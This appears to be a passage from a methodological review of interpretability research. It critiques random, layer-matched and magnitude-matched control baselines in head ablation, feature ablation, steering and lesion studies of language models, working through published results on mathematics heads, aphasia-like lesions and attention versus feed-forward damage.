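Ablating the random heads lowered GSM8K scores more than it lowered any of the general scores, which suggests that GSM8K is a fragile test. Its word problems take several steps, and one slip can spoil the answer. Even so, greater overall damage is unlikely to explain the effect of ablating the five maths heads, because the same paper reports a crossed double dissociation. Ablating those heads lowered mathematics by an average of 50.4 points and the general tests by 1.0, whereas ablating a single head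 in the first layer (number 31) lowered mathematics by only 5.8 points and the general average by 13.2.

The depth of the heads could still have contributed to the result. The two most important maths heads are in the middle of the network, and Bair and colleagues do not say that they matched their random heads by layer. Comparing the five maths heads with others from the same layers would show whether these heads matter for mathematics or whether most heads at that depth do.

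### Repeating the control at several sizes

A random control at one ablation size leaves open whether the result holds at other sizes. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) repeated the control at every number of heads they ablated. They studied how language models reason about everyday situations, such as where a painting is relative to someone who has turned around. In Google's Gemma 4 12B, they ranked heads by which kinds of changes to the prompt affected the model's answer through them. Content-sensitive heads responded more to changes in details that should not matter, such as replacing the painting with a mountain, while abstraction-sensitive heads responded more to changes in the relation itself, such as replacing "North" with "South".

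The researchers then ablated the top k content-sensitive heads and, separately, the top k abstraction-sensitive heads, increasing k step by step. At each step they also ablated five random sets of k heads from outside both groups. They measured how closely the model's answers tracked the accuracy of human participants. Ablating content-sensitive heads weakened this correlation much more than ablating random heads did. Without the random sets, a difference between the two groups could have meant either that the content-sensitive heads were unusually important or that the abstraction-sensitive heads were unusually unimportant.

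The evidence is mixed for Studdiford and Lupyan's claim that ablating abstraction-sensitive heads did even less harm than ablating random ones. In their regression for Gemma, ablating abstraction-sensitive heads left the correlation 0.20 higher than ablating content-sensitive heads did, and ablating random heads left it 0.21 higher, so the random ablations were if anything slightly milder. Across 15 models the corresponding figures were 0.138 and 0.124, which slightly favour their claim.

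The control also can't cover the full range of ablation sizes that Studdiford and Lupyan describe, which runs up to half of all the heads. The two target groups of k heads each come from opposite ends of one ranking, so together they use 2k heads. Once k exceeds a third of the total, fewer than k heads remain for a random set, and at one half none remain. Depth may also explain some of the difference between the target groups, because the content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers than the abstraction-sensitive ones, and the paper describes no matching for layer.

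In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) varied lesion size in two related models, OLMo and OLMoE. OLMo is an ordinary transformer. In OLMoE, the feed-forward half of each layer consists of 64 small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to eight of them. Wang and colleagues trained copies of both models on the speech of people with Broca's aphasia, which makes speech halting and ungrammatical, or Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but makes little sense. They ranked the units by their contribution to this training, then lesioned the top 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% in the original models by overwriting their weights with random values. In OLMoE, 2% is about 20 of the 1,024 experts.

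One study tested lesioned models on the text-based items of a clinical aphasia test, scored from 0 to 100. The intact models scored about 94, just above the clinical cut-off of 93.8. Random lesions also lowered the score, and larger ones lowered it more, but targeted lesions of the same size did more harm. The effect of a lesion therefore depends on both how many units are lesioned and which ones.

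In OLMoE, however, the targeted experts probably also handled the most tokens. An expert receives a training signal only from the tokens the router sends to it, so the contribution ranking favours experts that handle many tokens. Random experts may handle few, and lesioning them would then have little effect on anything the model does. A fairer comparison would use random experts matched for how often the router uses them.

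A difference in overall score could also reflect two degrees of severity rather than two kinds of aphasia. Wernicke lesions lowered the score faster than Broca lesions in OLMoE, which would happen if they were simply more damaging. The models' example replies are more suggestive. When asked "How are you today?", OLMoE with a Broca lesion answered only "Yes". But a few replies are weak evidence, especially since the two sets of units in OLMo had very similar profiles on tests of grammar.

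### Lesions spread evenly over the layers

Researchers can also avoid differences in depth by ablating the same share of weights in every layer. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, did this in six models. They scored each weight by its size multiplied by the training signal it received from English, Chinese and French texts, and zeroed the top 1% separately within each type of matrix in each layer. One lesion targeted a "core" of weights important for all three languages, and three others each targeted weights important mainly for one language.

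Cui and colleagues tested the effects of the lesions by using the models' activations to predict brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. The core lesion lowered the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60.32%. They also lesioned random weights, and cite the comparison as evidence that removing weights is not enough by itself to cause this drop.

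But the core lesion also destroyed the model's ability to predict text. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.79 million. A model this damaged would probably fail to predict anything, including brain activity. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the random control does not fully exclude this explanation. They propose varying the size of the lesions and comparing lesions that damage language modelling equally but remove different weights.

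The result might even come from a few weights. As described earlier, zeroing two critical weights raised the perplexity of OLMo-1B to nearly 48,000. A ranking by importance is likely to include any such weights, while a random 1% of the weights has only a 1% chance of including a particular one. The core lesion could then do far more damage than its random control almost entirely because of two or three of the millions of weights removed.

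The lesions for single languages are more informative. They removed the same share of weights from each layer as the core lesion did, but left the model largely functional. Matching lesions by number of weights and by layer therefore does little to equalise damage. In Mistral-8B, a lesion reduced the accuracy of the brain predictions most when its language matched the listeners'. If the English lesion harms predictions for English speakers more than the French lesion does, and the reverse holds for French speakers, this is a crossed double dissociation, which rules out overall damage as the explanation even without a random control.

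### Equal numbers, unequal work

When ablating a target set reliably does more harm than ablating random sets of the same size, a researcher can rule out that any set of that size would have had the same effect. If the random sets are also matched by layer, the researcher can rule out that any set of that size from those layers would have had it. These comparisons are useful because random ablations also do harm, as the aphasia scores and the six-point loss on GSM8K show. But they do not rule out that the parts in the target set have larger activations than random parts or contribute to more tasks.

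Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, give an example of the problem that involves activations. They looked for parts of language models that help to process stories. The parts with the largest effects were features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Using one set of texts, they selected 1,211 features in Llama 3.1 8B that activated more strongly on more story-like texts. They then tested these features on different texts and compared them with ten random sets of 1,211 features.

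Ablating the selected features lowered the agency ratings of the model's stories (how prominently characters act and respond to events) by 1.53 points on a five-point scale, while ablating random features lowered them by 0.06. Ablating the selected features also reduced accuracy at choosing the right ending for an English story by 6.4 percentage points more than ablating random features did, but reduced accuracy on elementary science questions by only 0.3 points more.

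However, Liu and colleagues chose these features because they are active when the model reads stories. Most random features are already zero on any given text, so ablating them changes nothing. The two ablations therefore probably disturbed the network by very different amounts, even though they removed the same number of features. The science questions don't fully resolve this, because the selected features may also be less active there, in which case ablating them would disturb the network less. One could reply that being active on stories is part of what makes a feature a narrative one, which is reasonable if the claim is that the intact model relies on these features for stories. Showing that the features' content matters, and not just the size of their activations, would require random interventions that change the activations by the same amount.

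The clearest examples of general work are what Bair and colleagues call universal heads, which nearly every task needs. Their search for task-specific heads sometimes returned these heads, and they removed them from the results. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating head 29 in the second layer lowered mathematics scores by 81.3 points, more than ablating all five maths heads did. A researcher who tested only mathematics would find that ablating this head lowered scores far more than ablating five random ones, and might well call it a maths head. But ablating it also lowered scores by 63.4 points on programming and 37.9 on the general tests, and the model began to repeat itself. Choosing the random heads from the same layer would probably not have revealed the mistake either, since Bair and colleagues list only one other universal head among the 32 in that layer.

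Universal heads were typically in the first two layers of the models that had them. Four of the five heads that Huang selected in GPT-2 small are in its first two layers, and ablating the five substantially harmed addition as well as copying. Some of the five may also be universal heads, which would explain why they beat both random controls so easily but failed the test of selectivity.

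## Comparisons with random interventions of the same magnitude

Ablations like that of the narrative features need a magnitude-matched control. This is a random intervention that changes the activations as much as the target intervention does, regardless of how many components it alters.

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a sum, a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where aᵢ is how active feature i is and dᵢ is its fixed direction. Ablating a set of features subtracts their terms, and the length of the subtracted vector measures the internal disturbance. Suppose the feature directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Ablating three target features with activations of 10, 8 and 6 then subtracts a vector of length √(100 + 64 + 36), or about 14.1. A control that ablates three random features with activations of 1 subtracts a vector of length √3, or about 1.7, so it disturbs the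 network only about an eighth as much. Matching the length would take 200 such features, because the squared activations add up to the squared length.

### Adding features until the lengths match

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a control of this kind to study chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes before it answers. They ran each question twice, once with a direct answer and once with chain of thought, and identified the features active at the answer position in both runs. They subtracted these shared features from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell.

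The control works as follows:

1. Take the features that are active in the direct run but not in the run with reasoning.
2. Put them in random order and add them to a set one at a time.
3. Stop when the combined vector of the set, v_random, is about as long as the combined vector of the shared features, v_target. The condition is | ‖v_random‖ − ‖v_target‖ | ≤ τ · ‖v_target‖, where τ is a chosen tolerance.
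4. Subtract v_random from the activation and measure the fall in probability.

Another control takes as many features from the same pool as there are shared features. Every feature in the pool is active, so even this number-matched control avoids ablating features that are already zero. These are the average falls in probability on the ARC-Easy science questions:

| Model | Shared features | Same number of other features | Other features matched for length |
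|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Wang and colleagues describe the effects of the controls as close to zero and conclude that neither the number of features nor the magnitude of the ablation explains the effect of the shared features. That is a fair summary for the larger Gemma model, but in Llama the length-matched control had nearly half the effect of the target.

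The lengths also may not have matched. The pool of other features was smaller than the target set in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, so the control may have run out of features before it reached the required length. For Llama on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, there were on average 13.4 shared features and only 4.2 others.

The features in the control pool may also have been weak. Ablating the most active features did only slightly more harm than ablating an equal number of shared features. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that reuse matters as much as magnitude, but the two sets may have been nearly the same. In that case, the target set contained the strong features, leaving the weak ones for the control.

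If the shared features were stronger, a control matched to them by length would have to remove more features than one matched by number, and it should usually do more harm. In the direct run, the length-matched control did less harm in 16 of the 20 combinations. When Wang and colleagues repeated the ablations with written reasoning, it did more harm in 12 combinations and less in eight. For Qwen3 8B on LogiQA, matching by length instead of number raised the control's effect in that run from 0.07 to 0.17, still far below the 0.72 for the shared features. Length is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but measurements of the length each control actually removed would be much better evidence than the matching rule alone.

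### Adding random directions

Matching magnitudes is easier when researchers add a vector to an activation, because they can choose the vector's length. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* to test whether models can report changes to their own activations. Because this control adds vectors rather than ablating components, it can show whether the size of a disturbance explains a response, but not what any component does.

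Each prompt listed ten labelled tokens. The researchers added a vector to the hidden state at one of them, or made no change, and asked the model to name the affected position or answer "none". The vector represented a concept. It was the difference between the model's activation for "Tell me about" followed by a word and the average activation for the same request with other words. In the control, they replaced it with a random direction of the same length, three to six times the length of the original activation. With digits as labels, the results were:

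| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vector: named the correct position | 48.34% | 71.63% | 84.16% |
| Random direction: named the correct position | 0.84% | 6.71% | 0% |
| Random direction: named any position | 3.37% | 24.90% | 4.59% |
| No change: named any position | 3.33% | 30.00% | 6.67% |

The models named a position about as often after a random change as after no change, so a large change alone was not enough to make them name one.

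The comparison is still biased towards the concept vectors, because Zou and colleagues screened them but not the 600 random directions. They searched each model's English vocabulary for the 300 concepts that the model located most accurately, then tested it on 100 of these with new tokens. An equal search might have found some random directions that worked in Llama, where a few could have succeeded despite the average of 6.71%. It would have found none among the 600 in Gemma, which identified the correct position in fewer than ten of 180,000 trials. Some concept vectors also failed to produce reports, so pointing towards a real concept is not sufficient.

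### Changing direction or length by the same distance

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) compares the harm from changing a hidden state's direction with the harm from changing its length, after matching the two changes by how far they move the hidden state. Scaling a hidden state h by a factor α moves it by |1 − α| · ‖h‖, and rotating it by an angle θ moves it by ‖h‖ · √(2(1 − cos θ)). For a hidden state of length 20, a distance of 5 corresponds to scaling by 0.75 or 1.25, or to rotating by about 14 degrees.

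They applied these changes in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, a 24-layer language model, and measured its loss and its accuracy on subject-verb agreement. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and it was 4.11 in the intact model. Accuracy is how often the model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. The intact model scored 89.5%, and guessing would give 50%.

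| Distance | Rise in loss: rotation | Rise in loss: scaling | Agreement: rotation | Agreement: scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.76 | 0.70 | 87.9% | 69.1% |
| 10 | 7.06 | 3.26 | 77.1% | 56.0% |
| 15 | 7.72 | 4.60 | 67.4% | 53.5% |

Rotation raised the loss more than scaling did at every distance, while scaling harmed agreement more. This is a crossed double dissociation between two kinds of change, not between two components.

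The distances were equal only at the start. From a starting distance of 5, the rotated activations were 123.8 units away from the intact ones by the last layer, and the scaled activations were 38.9 units away. Rotation may therefore have raised the loss more because it disturbed the later layers more. That can't explain the agreement scores, where scaling did more harm despite its smaller final disturbance.

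The result is even clearer when we compare different distances. Rotation by a distance of 5 raised the loss by 3.76 and left agreement at 87.9%. Scaling by a distance of 10 raised the loss slightly less, by 3.26, but lowered agreement to 56.0%. As explained earlier, a single quantity of damage could not produce this pattern, so the double dissociation holds in Pythia-410M even though the matching broke down after layer 8.

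Direction and length may not have these roles in language models generally. In TinyLlama, scaling by a distance of 2 raised the loss about five times as much as rotation did, the reverse of the Pythia result. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the difference may come from normalisation, which rescales each vector before it enters a layer. This is at best a partial explanation, because TinyLlama's form of normalisation also removes differences in length. Another possibility is that TinyLlama's hidden states were shorter, so the same distance was a larger change relative to their length. Vardhan and Teja also tested only one kind of grammatical rule, which further limits how far their results generalise.

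### Directions of equal length are not ablations of equal extent

Researchers often ablate a single direction, such as one that distinguishes refusals from answers. They replace each activation h with

h − (h · v̂) v̂,

where v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. This operation, called projecting out v̂, removes only the part of h that lies along v̂. The length it removes is ‖h‖ · |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between h and v̂.

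As a control, researchers usually project out a random direction "of equal norm", meaning equal length. Matching lengths equalizes the initial disturbance when vectors are added to activations, but it has no effect on projection, because the formula first scales every direction to length 1. For a given activation, the size of the disturbance from projection depends only on the cosine of the angle between the activation and the direction removed.

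A random direction usually has a very small cosine with the activation h. In a space of d dimensions, the squared cosines between h and any d perpendicular directions add up to 1, so they average 1/d, and a typical cosine is 1/√d. With 8,192 dimensions, this is about 1/90. Projecting out a random direction therefore typically removes a component about 1.1% as long as h, whereas projecting out a fitted direction with a cosine of 0.3 removes a component 30% as long as h, which is about 27 times as large.

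A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures about √(k/d) of a vector's length, according to *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026). A random control would therefore have to remove about 737 of the 8,192 dimensions to capture 30% of a vector's length. Random subspaces also overlap very little. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) calculates that the average angle between two small random subspaces in a space of about 4,000 dimensions is 88.7 degrees, almost a right angle.

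*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own control. The study concerns models that misbehave broadly after training on a narrow task, and it projects out a small subspace during that training. The random control has the same number of dimensions and acts at the same layers, but it removes a much smaller share of the activations. The result could therefore reflect something specific to the chosen subspace, or only the larger share of activations removed. Separating these explanations would require a random subspace that carries an equal share of the activations, which the study did not test.

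### A fitted and a random direction in Llama

The same calculation changes how to read an ablation in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026). Given 100 requests with a slightly inappropriate framing, Llama 3.3 70B answered 58 and mostly asked for clarification on the other 42. Jalal-Kamali fitted a direction on half of the requests by taking the difference between the two groups' average activations at layer 40. He tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. In each test, he projected out either this direction or a random one at all 80 layers.

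| Test half | Clarifications, intact | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 of 50 | 9 | 19 |
| Second | 23 of 50 | 5 | 23 |

The activations have 8,192 dimensions and a median length of 12.1 at layer 40. Projecting out a random direction would typically remove a component of length about 0.13. Projecting out a fitted direction with a cosine of 0.3 with the activation would remove 3.6, though the paper does not report the actual cosine. Drawing more random directions would not help, because nearly all of them would remove about 1% of the activation's length.

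Jalal-Kamali points out that removing the random direction had some effect, since it changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses. But this doesn't show that the intervention was comparable in size. The model always chose its most probable next token, so a tiny change could alter one choice between almost equally probable tokens, and with it all the text that followed.

The null result shows that running the model with a projection at every layer does not by itself stop the requests for clarification, and that the requests persist under small disturbances that change the wording. It does not show whether an equally large disturbance in another direction would reduce them as much as removing the fitted direction did.

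A different experiment in the same study partly answers that question. Adding a vector of length 12 along the fitted direction raised the clarification rate from 40% to 86%, and adding one of the same length in the opposite direction lowered it to 0%. Both vectors moved the activations equally far at the point of intervention, and general damage from a change of that size would be unlikely to have opposite effects, so the direction itself must matter. This supports the claim that moving activations along the direction can control the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of how much the intact model relies on that direction.

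### Which random directions make a fair baseline

Even a random vector of the right length can be too weak a baseline. Real activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, so an isotropic random vector (one drawn evenly from all directions) points almost entirely along directions that the network seldom uses, and it may have little effect on later layers.

A random direction drawn from the dimensions where activations are largest can remove much more of an activation than one drawn uniformly from the whole space. Suppose ten of the 8,192 dimensions contain 90% of an activation's squared length. A random direction drawn from those ten has a typical cosine of √(0.9/10) = 0.3 with the activation, the same as the fitted direction in the example above, so projecting out either one would be an ablation of about the same extent.

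*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes baselines of this kind for studies that push activations in various directions and measure how the output changes. One generates artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, so that they vary in the same directions. Another uses the difference between two real activations from a sample of two million tokens. If the network represents concepts as directions, this difference is a mixture of real concepts. The paper also identifies a problem with an earlier baseline, which moved an activation towards another chosen at random. This subtracts part of the original activation as well as adding part of the other.

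*SteerCheck* (2026) compares a target vector with three kinds of random vector. Isotropic vectors match the target only in length. Vectors of the second kind are drawn from the eight dimensions in which activations vary most. The third and strictest kind is built from the paired examples that produced the target. If the target is the average difference between the activations for two versions of each prompt, the control is the average of the same differences after giving each one a random sign. This keeps the same data and method but removes the consistent contrast between the two versions.

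But more realistic controls can overlap with the target. Two random directions within the same eight dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√8, or about 0.35, so projecting out one removes part of the other. Flipping signs can cause even more overlap. If every pair of prompts differed by exactly the same vector, the average after random flips would lie along the same line as the target, unless the flips cancelled exactly. Projecting out either one would then be the same ablation, and the comparison would show no difference even if the direction were essential. *SteerCheck* therefore measures how closely its sign-flipped vectors align with the target.

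The right baseline depends on the claim. Zou and colleagues ask whether models report any sufficiently large change, and isotropic vectors are a reasonable test of this because they move an activation far from its usual range. They are a poor test of whether a particular concept matters, because that requires a comparison with other directions the network uses. For a projection, one could draw control directions from differences between real activations, remove their overlap with the target direction, and keep those for which the removed component has a similar average length to the target's.

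Beating a random baseline also doesn't identify what a direction represents. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared vectors meant to change a model's behaviour with five random directions of the same length. On multiple-choice questions, the vectors' average effect relative to the random directions was 4.94 in standardised units, ranging only from 4.84 to 5.06 across random draws. When the researchers reversed the encoding of the answers, the average effect fell to zero. This could happen if a push towards the intended behaviour and a push towards a particular answer label cancelled out, which the comparison with random directions alone would not have revealed.

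## A stratified comparison of attention and feed-forward lesions

Roll and colleagues compared lesions in the attention half of a layer with lesions in its feed-forward half, keeping the model, layer and severity the same, rather than comparing a chosen lesion with random ones. They were responding partly to claims, such as Wang and colleagues', that lesioned language models reproduce particular types of human aphasia. They concluded that lesions in the two halves produce different patterns of language symptoms, and tried in several ways to rule out the possibility that the patterns differ only because feed-forward lesions are larger.

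### Seven matrices in 90 layers

The five models, each with about a billion weights, are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, and an instruction-tuned Gemma 3. Gemma has 26 layers and the others have 16 each, for a total of 90. In every layer, the researchers lesioned the four attention matrices and the three feed-forward matrices one at a time, at severities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each layer at each severity forms one stratum, so there are 360 strata of seven lesions each.

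Each lesioned model then answered 20 prompts, always choosing the most probable next token and stopping after at most 80 tokens. Five prompts asked for connected text, such as a description of a happy childhood memory. The other 15 asked the model to repeat a word or sentence exactly, answer a yes-or-no question or pick a word from a list of six.

### From text to a symptom profile

The prompts and scoring come from *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2025), which adapts a clinical aphasia test for models that only read and write text. A scorer marks whether each response shows symptoms such as invented words, missing function words ("the", "of"), repetition and unclear meaning. The lesion study used 21 symptoms, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scorer.

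The scoring is not very reliable. In the 2025 study, speech-language pathologists scored 561 texts, including 82 that were each scored by two or three pathologists. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.286 between the experts and 0.255 between Gemini and the experts' majority verdict. Gemini therefore agreed with the experts almost as much as they agreed with one another, but both levels of agreement were low. Random scoring errors would make real differences between lesions harder to see, while consistently misjudging one kind of damaged text could create a false difference.

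A lesion's symptom profile is the list of 21 rates, each being the share of its responses that show one symptom. Roll and colleagues subtracted the average attention profile from the average feed-forward profile within each stratum, then averaged these differences over the strata. If D(j) is the resulting difference for symptom j, the distance between the two kinds of lesion is

distance = √( D(1)² + D(2)² + … + D(21)² ).

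If feed-forward lesions raised one symptom by 3 points more than attention lesions did, another by 4 points more, and the rest by the same amount, the distance would be 5 points.

### The main result

The distance over all 360 strata was 3.73 percentage points (95% interval 2.45 to 5.66). Over the 90 strata where the whole matrix was removed, it was 8.05 points (95% interval 4.45 to 14.46). A distance cannot be negative, so an interval above zero is not evidence of a difference on its own. Shuffling the names of the seven matrices within each stratum gives better evidence, because it rarely produced a distance as large as the observed one (p = 0.0002).

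That test treats the strata as independent, although each layer supplies four of them and each model at least 64. Grouping the results by model gives p = 0.091, and grouping them by model family gives p = 0.333. These appear to be the lowest values the tests could return. The test randomly reverses the direction of each model's difference. With five models there are 32 possible sets of directions, and reversing all five leaves the distance unchanged, so at least two of the 32 tie with the real result. The p-value is then at least (2 + 1)/(32 + 1) = 0.091, by the formula given earlier for random controls. Five models from three families are too few to show that the result would hold for language models in general, as the paper acknowledges.

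Unclear meaning was 2.72 points more common after feed-forward lesions than after attention lesions, and this difference accounts for over half of the squared distance. False starts were also more common after feed-forward lesions, by 0.98 points. No other symptom differed reliably after correction for the number of tests. The paper says attention damage disproportionately harms fluency, which is hard to reconcile with the result for false starts, since it classes them as a fluency symptom.

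The eight symptoms that differed most were all more common after feed-forward lesions. They account for nearly all of the squared distance, so any other symptom can have been at most about 0.7 points more common after attention lesions. The averages therefore do not show a clear crossed double dissociation, which would require some symptoms to be reliably more common after attention lesions. Damage that varies only in amount could produce this pattern if feed-forward lesions caused more of it and some symptoms were more sensitive to it than others.

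### Equal severity, unequal damage

Lesions of equal severity can remove different numbers of weights, as the Llama matrix sizes given earlier show. Every feed-forward matrix in that model is larger than every attention matrix, so shuffling the names of the matrices also shuffles their sizes. Roll and colleagues compared all 35 ways of dividing the seven matrices into a group of three and a group of four, and found the largest distance when the three feed-forward matrices formed the group of three. In Llama, this division also separates the larger matrices from the smaller ones.

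Feed-forward lesions also disturbed the hidden state more than key lesions did. In a small test on Gemma, the peak change was about twice as large. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was about ten times as large.

Raw symptom rates were slightly higher after feed-forward lesions than after attention lesions. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after feed-forward lesions and 56.8% after attention lesions, and the average numbers of symptoms per response were 1.445 and 1.350. Intact models also show symptoms on this test, partly because always choosing the most probable token encourages repetition. On the connected-text prompts, the average rate for repetition, fixed phrases and drifting off topic was 32.3% in intact models and 33.4% in lesioned ones. A fair comparison of damage would therefore subtract the intact rate first. If intact models averaged 1.25 symptoms per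 response, for example, attention lesions would have added 0.10 and feed-forward lesions 0.195, nearly twice as many.

### Random lesions with equal numbers of weights

To test whether the number of zeroed weights explains the damage, the researchers zeroed the whole key matrix in each of Gemma's first 13 layers and, separately, the gate matrix in the same layers. They compared each lesion with three random lesions of the same number of weights. The intact model's responses averaged 27.4 in length.

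| Matrix | Weights zeroed | Response length, chosen matrix | Response length, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 3.8 million | 2.9 | 27.3 |
| Gate | 103.5 million | 1.0 | 36.3 |

Zeroing 103.5 million random weights did not shorten the responses, but zeroing 3.8 million key weights almost eliminated them, so the number of weights removed is a poor guide to output damage. The main experiment gives this some support, since at a severity of 0.25, feed-forward lesions in Gemma and Llama removed more weights than attention lesions but produced slightly fewer of the symptoms typical of feed-forward damage.

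However, the control compares key and gate lesions separately with random lesions, not with each other at equal damage. Random lesions are also mild for their size, because scattered damage leaves most of each matrix working. The control works less well for symptoms than for length. In a further test of key, gate and up lesions at severities of 0.75 and 1, random lesions produced symptoms in a larger share of responses than targeted lesions did in four of the six comparisons. A response reduced to a single punctuation mark can show few symptoms.

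### Matching on visible damage

Roll and colleagues next adjusted for features of the damaged text. These distances are averaged over the strata in the same way as the main result, so they can be compared with it:

| Adjustment | Distance (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.73 |
| Subtract each profile's average symptom rate | 3.21 |
| Match on response length | 3.25 |
| Match on number of symptoms | 4.60 |
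| Match on both | 4.22 |
| Remove what length and variety of words predict | 2.52 |
| Also remove what repeated words predict | 2.10 |

Subtracting the average symptom rate would remove a difference in damage only if extra damage raised every symptom equally. Suppose a heavier lesion raises three symptoms by 4, 2 and 0 points more than a lighter one. Subtracting the average of 2 leaves differences of 2, 0 and −2, a vector about 2.8 points long, although the lesions differ only in how much damage they do. Damage raises the real symptoms very unequally. Lesioned models repeated themselves in 43.4% of outputs but had trouble finding words in only 0.3%.

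Matching is a better approach, but the matches here were poor. For each feed-forward lesion, the researchers chose the most similar of the four attention lesions in its stratum. The typical gap was about 0.7 standard deviations for either length or number of symptoms. If a feed-forward lesion did more damage than all four attention lesions, no good match existed. This overlap problem, described earlier, could leave a difference in damage between the matched groups.

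Regressing out length and variety of words reduced the distance by about a third, and regressing out repeated words as well brought the reduction to 44%. Some of the measured difference may therefore reflect simple features of the text. But repetition is one of the symptoms, so these adjustments can also remove part of a real difference between the two kinds of lesion. Like any matching on the consequences of damage, they can address only the kind of deficit, and they do so imperfectly.

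### Matching on divergence and hidden-state change

The most direct attempts to equalise damage used four layers from each of two models, base Llama and Gemma. Roll and colleagues matched each feed-forward lesion with the attention lesion in the same layer that caused the most similar KL divergence in the next-token probabilities. The two lesions could differ in severity, which made close matches much easier to find. The team repeated the search using the change in the last token's hidden state at the final layer, and then using both measures together. Each search gave 96 pairs.

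| Matched on | Typical mismatch | Median distance | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 5% | 28.3 points | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Hidden-state change | 1% | 28.3 points | 17.0 | 46.2 |
| Both | 7% and 5% | 27.2 points | 16.7 | 39.8 |

The 28 points measure distance between single lesions, while the main result of 3.73 is the length of an average difference, so comparing them doesn't show that matching made the difference much larger. Averaging signed differences can cancel random variation between lesions, but that variation always adds to a distance. Suppose a feed-forward lesion has 30 points more repetition than its match in one pair and 30 points less in another. The distance is 30 points in each pair, but the average difference is zero.

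There is a great deal of such variation, because each lesion's profile rests on only 20 prompts, and one response changes a rate by 5 points. Suppose two lesions have the same underlying rates, equal to the study's averages of 43.4% for repetition, 39.4% for drifting off topic and 14.4% for unclear meaning. If every response were an independent draw, the typical distance between their measured profiles would be

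√( (2/20) · (0.434 · 0.566 + 0.394 · 0.606 + 0.144 · 0.856) ) ≈ 0.25,

or 25 points, from these three symptoms alone. The real figure could be lower, because both lesions face the same prompts and some prompts produce symptoms much more readily than others. Still, a distance of 28 points between two lesions is not by itself evidence that they do different kinds of damage. The larger distances in Llama may partly reflect its higher symptom rates, since instruction tuning, which this Llama model lacks, reduced the number of symptoms by 81%.

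The obvious baseline is the distance between two attention lesions with equal KL divergence, which Roll and colleagues do not report. If two such lesions were also typically 28 points apart, the matched comparison would give no reason to distinguish attention from feed-forward damage. If they were 10 points apart, the matched comparison would be strong evidence of a difference. Roll and colleagues also do not report the distance between single attention and feed-forward lesions before matching.

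The researchers could get a figure comparable with 3.73 from the same 96 pairs by averaging the signed differences and then taking the length of the result. But random variation of about 28 points per pair would still leave about 2.9 points (28/√96) in the average. That is nearly as large as the effect they are looking for, so a convincing test would need many more pairs, or more prompts for each lesion.

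The divergence used for matching covers only the next token, while symptoms develop over up to 80 tokens. For partial lesions, the researchers may also have measured the divergence with one random mask and the symptoms with another. They acknowledge both problems and say that lesions still need to be matched over the whole generated text and on the size of the disturbance in every layer.

### How large is the difference?

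Raising the severity by one step, such as from 0.5 to 0.75, moved the profile by a median of 3.68 points. The 3.73-point difference between attention and feed-forward lesions is 1.01 times as large. The explanation based on size is therefore at least plausible in scale, since feed-forward lesions would produce a difference of about this size if they acted like attention lesions one step more severe. Comparing the directions of the two changes would test this explanation further. If higher severity raised the same symptoms in the same proportions as switching from attention to feed-forward lesions, there would be little need to suppose that the two halves of the layer have different functions.

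A single lesion's profile is weak evidence of where the lesion was. The researchers trained a classifier on four models to tell feed-forward from attention lesions, and tested it on the fifth. Its AUROC was 0.582, meaning it gave a randomly chosen feed-forward lesion a higher feed-forward score than a randomly chosen attention lesion 58.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two types of lesion differ slightly on average, but most individual lesions do not clearly show the difference.

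They also tested how much the choice of weights matters by repeating lesions of Gemma at a severity of 0.75 with new random masks. On simple text features, such as length and repetition, key and feed-forward lesions were only 1.04 times as far apart as two lesions of the same matrix with different masks. On ten symptoms scored by another model, Gemma 4, the distances were 17.3 and 13.5 points, a ratio of 1.27. Changing the mask alone therefore moved the profile by 13.5 points, almost as much as the 16 to 17 points between matched lesions in Gemma, though this comparison is rough because the scorers and symptom lists differ.

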